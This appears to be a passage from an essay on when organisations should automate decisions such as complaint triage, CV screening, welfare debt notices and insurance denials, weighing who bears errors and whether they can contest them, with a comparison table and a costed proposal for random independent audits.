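People often want a business to attend to their small matters, though the case for leaving such matters alone is strongest when attention means a demand or a refusal. A company that gets 50,000 complaints a year might have staff read one in twenty. If three customers write that the same heater gives off smoke, there is a 14% chance that anyone reads any of the three letters. A model that reads every complaint and recognises such a letter 80% of the time would find at least one in 99% of cases.

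Neglect hurts applicants too. When an employer can interview only some of them, the rest are rejected on their CVs or hear nothing. In Jabarian and Henkel's hiring experiment, applicants given an AI interviewer received more job offers, and people still made the hiring decisions. Human contact isn't always kinder than automated contact. In Goetze and colleagues' debt collection experiment, people thought human collectors were fairer but felt more stigma when dealing with them.

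Robodebt's data could also have helped recipients. The department looked for people whose reported income was too low, but some people report too much, for instance by entering a payment twice, and are underpaid as a result. With real fortnightly pay records, software could look for both mistakes at about the same cost. An organisation that automates only the search for money owed to it is choosing to leave underpayments unchecked, and it usually has a financial incentive to do so.

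### Who bears the error

The company that uses a model to check its freight bills bears most of the errors itself, because it loses $40 on each overcharge the model misses. It only has to ask whether the gain exceeds the cost. When someone else bears the error, the organisation also has to ask whether that person will find out and whether contesting the result would be worth the trouble to them.

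| Decision | Who bears a mistake | Do they learn of it? | Can they contest it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt notice | The recipient | Yes, by letter | Only with old pay records |
| PXDX denial | The patient | They learn of the refusal, but may not learn how Cigna reached it | Yes, though Cigna expected 5% to try |
| Rejected CV | The applicant, and the employer who misses a good worker | They may hear of the rejection but rarely of the reason | Rarely |
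| Chatbot's offer to a small supplier | The supplier | Yes, before agreeing | Yes, by refusing |
| Complaint that a model files as trivial | The customer | No | Only by writing again |

The supplier case passes easily, because the old terms stay in force if there is no deal. The complaint case fails both tests, but automating it may still be right if nobody read most complaints before, because the comparison has to be with what happened to the person previously. The shop worker in the Robodebt example was better off when nobody looked at her case, but the customer with the smoking heater was worse off.

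*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents*, a review of 40 representative works on hiring software, found none establishing that software can safely make the final employment decision. None evaluated usefulness, fairness, privacy and security together. The review argues that a good system should support decisions people can contest.

When a decision fails the test, organisations can improve it without having someone read every case. They can let the model approve cases but not reject them, as California does for medical claims. They can also make decisions easier to contest by stating the reason in the letter, accepting a one-line reply, and getting missing records themselves when they have the power to.

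They also need a measure of mistakes that doesn't depend on who complains. If Cigna had independent doctors review 300 random nerve test denials at $300 each, it would spend $90,000, less than 4% of what the denials save. If a fifth of the denials were wrong, the doctors would find about 60 mistakes, including those affecting patients who had already paid the bill.
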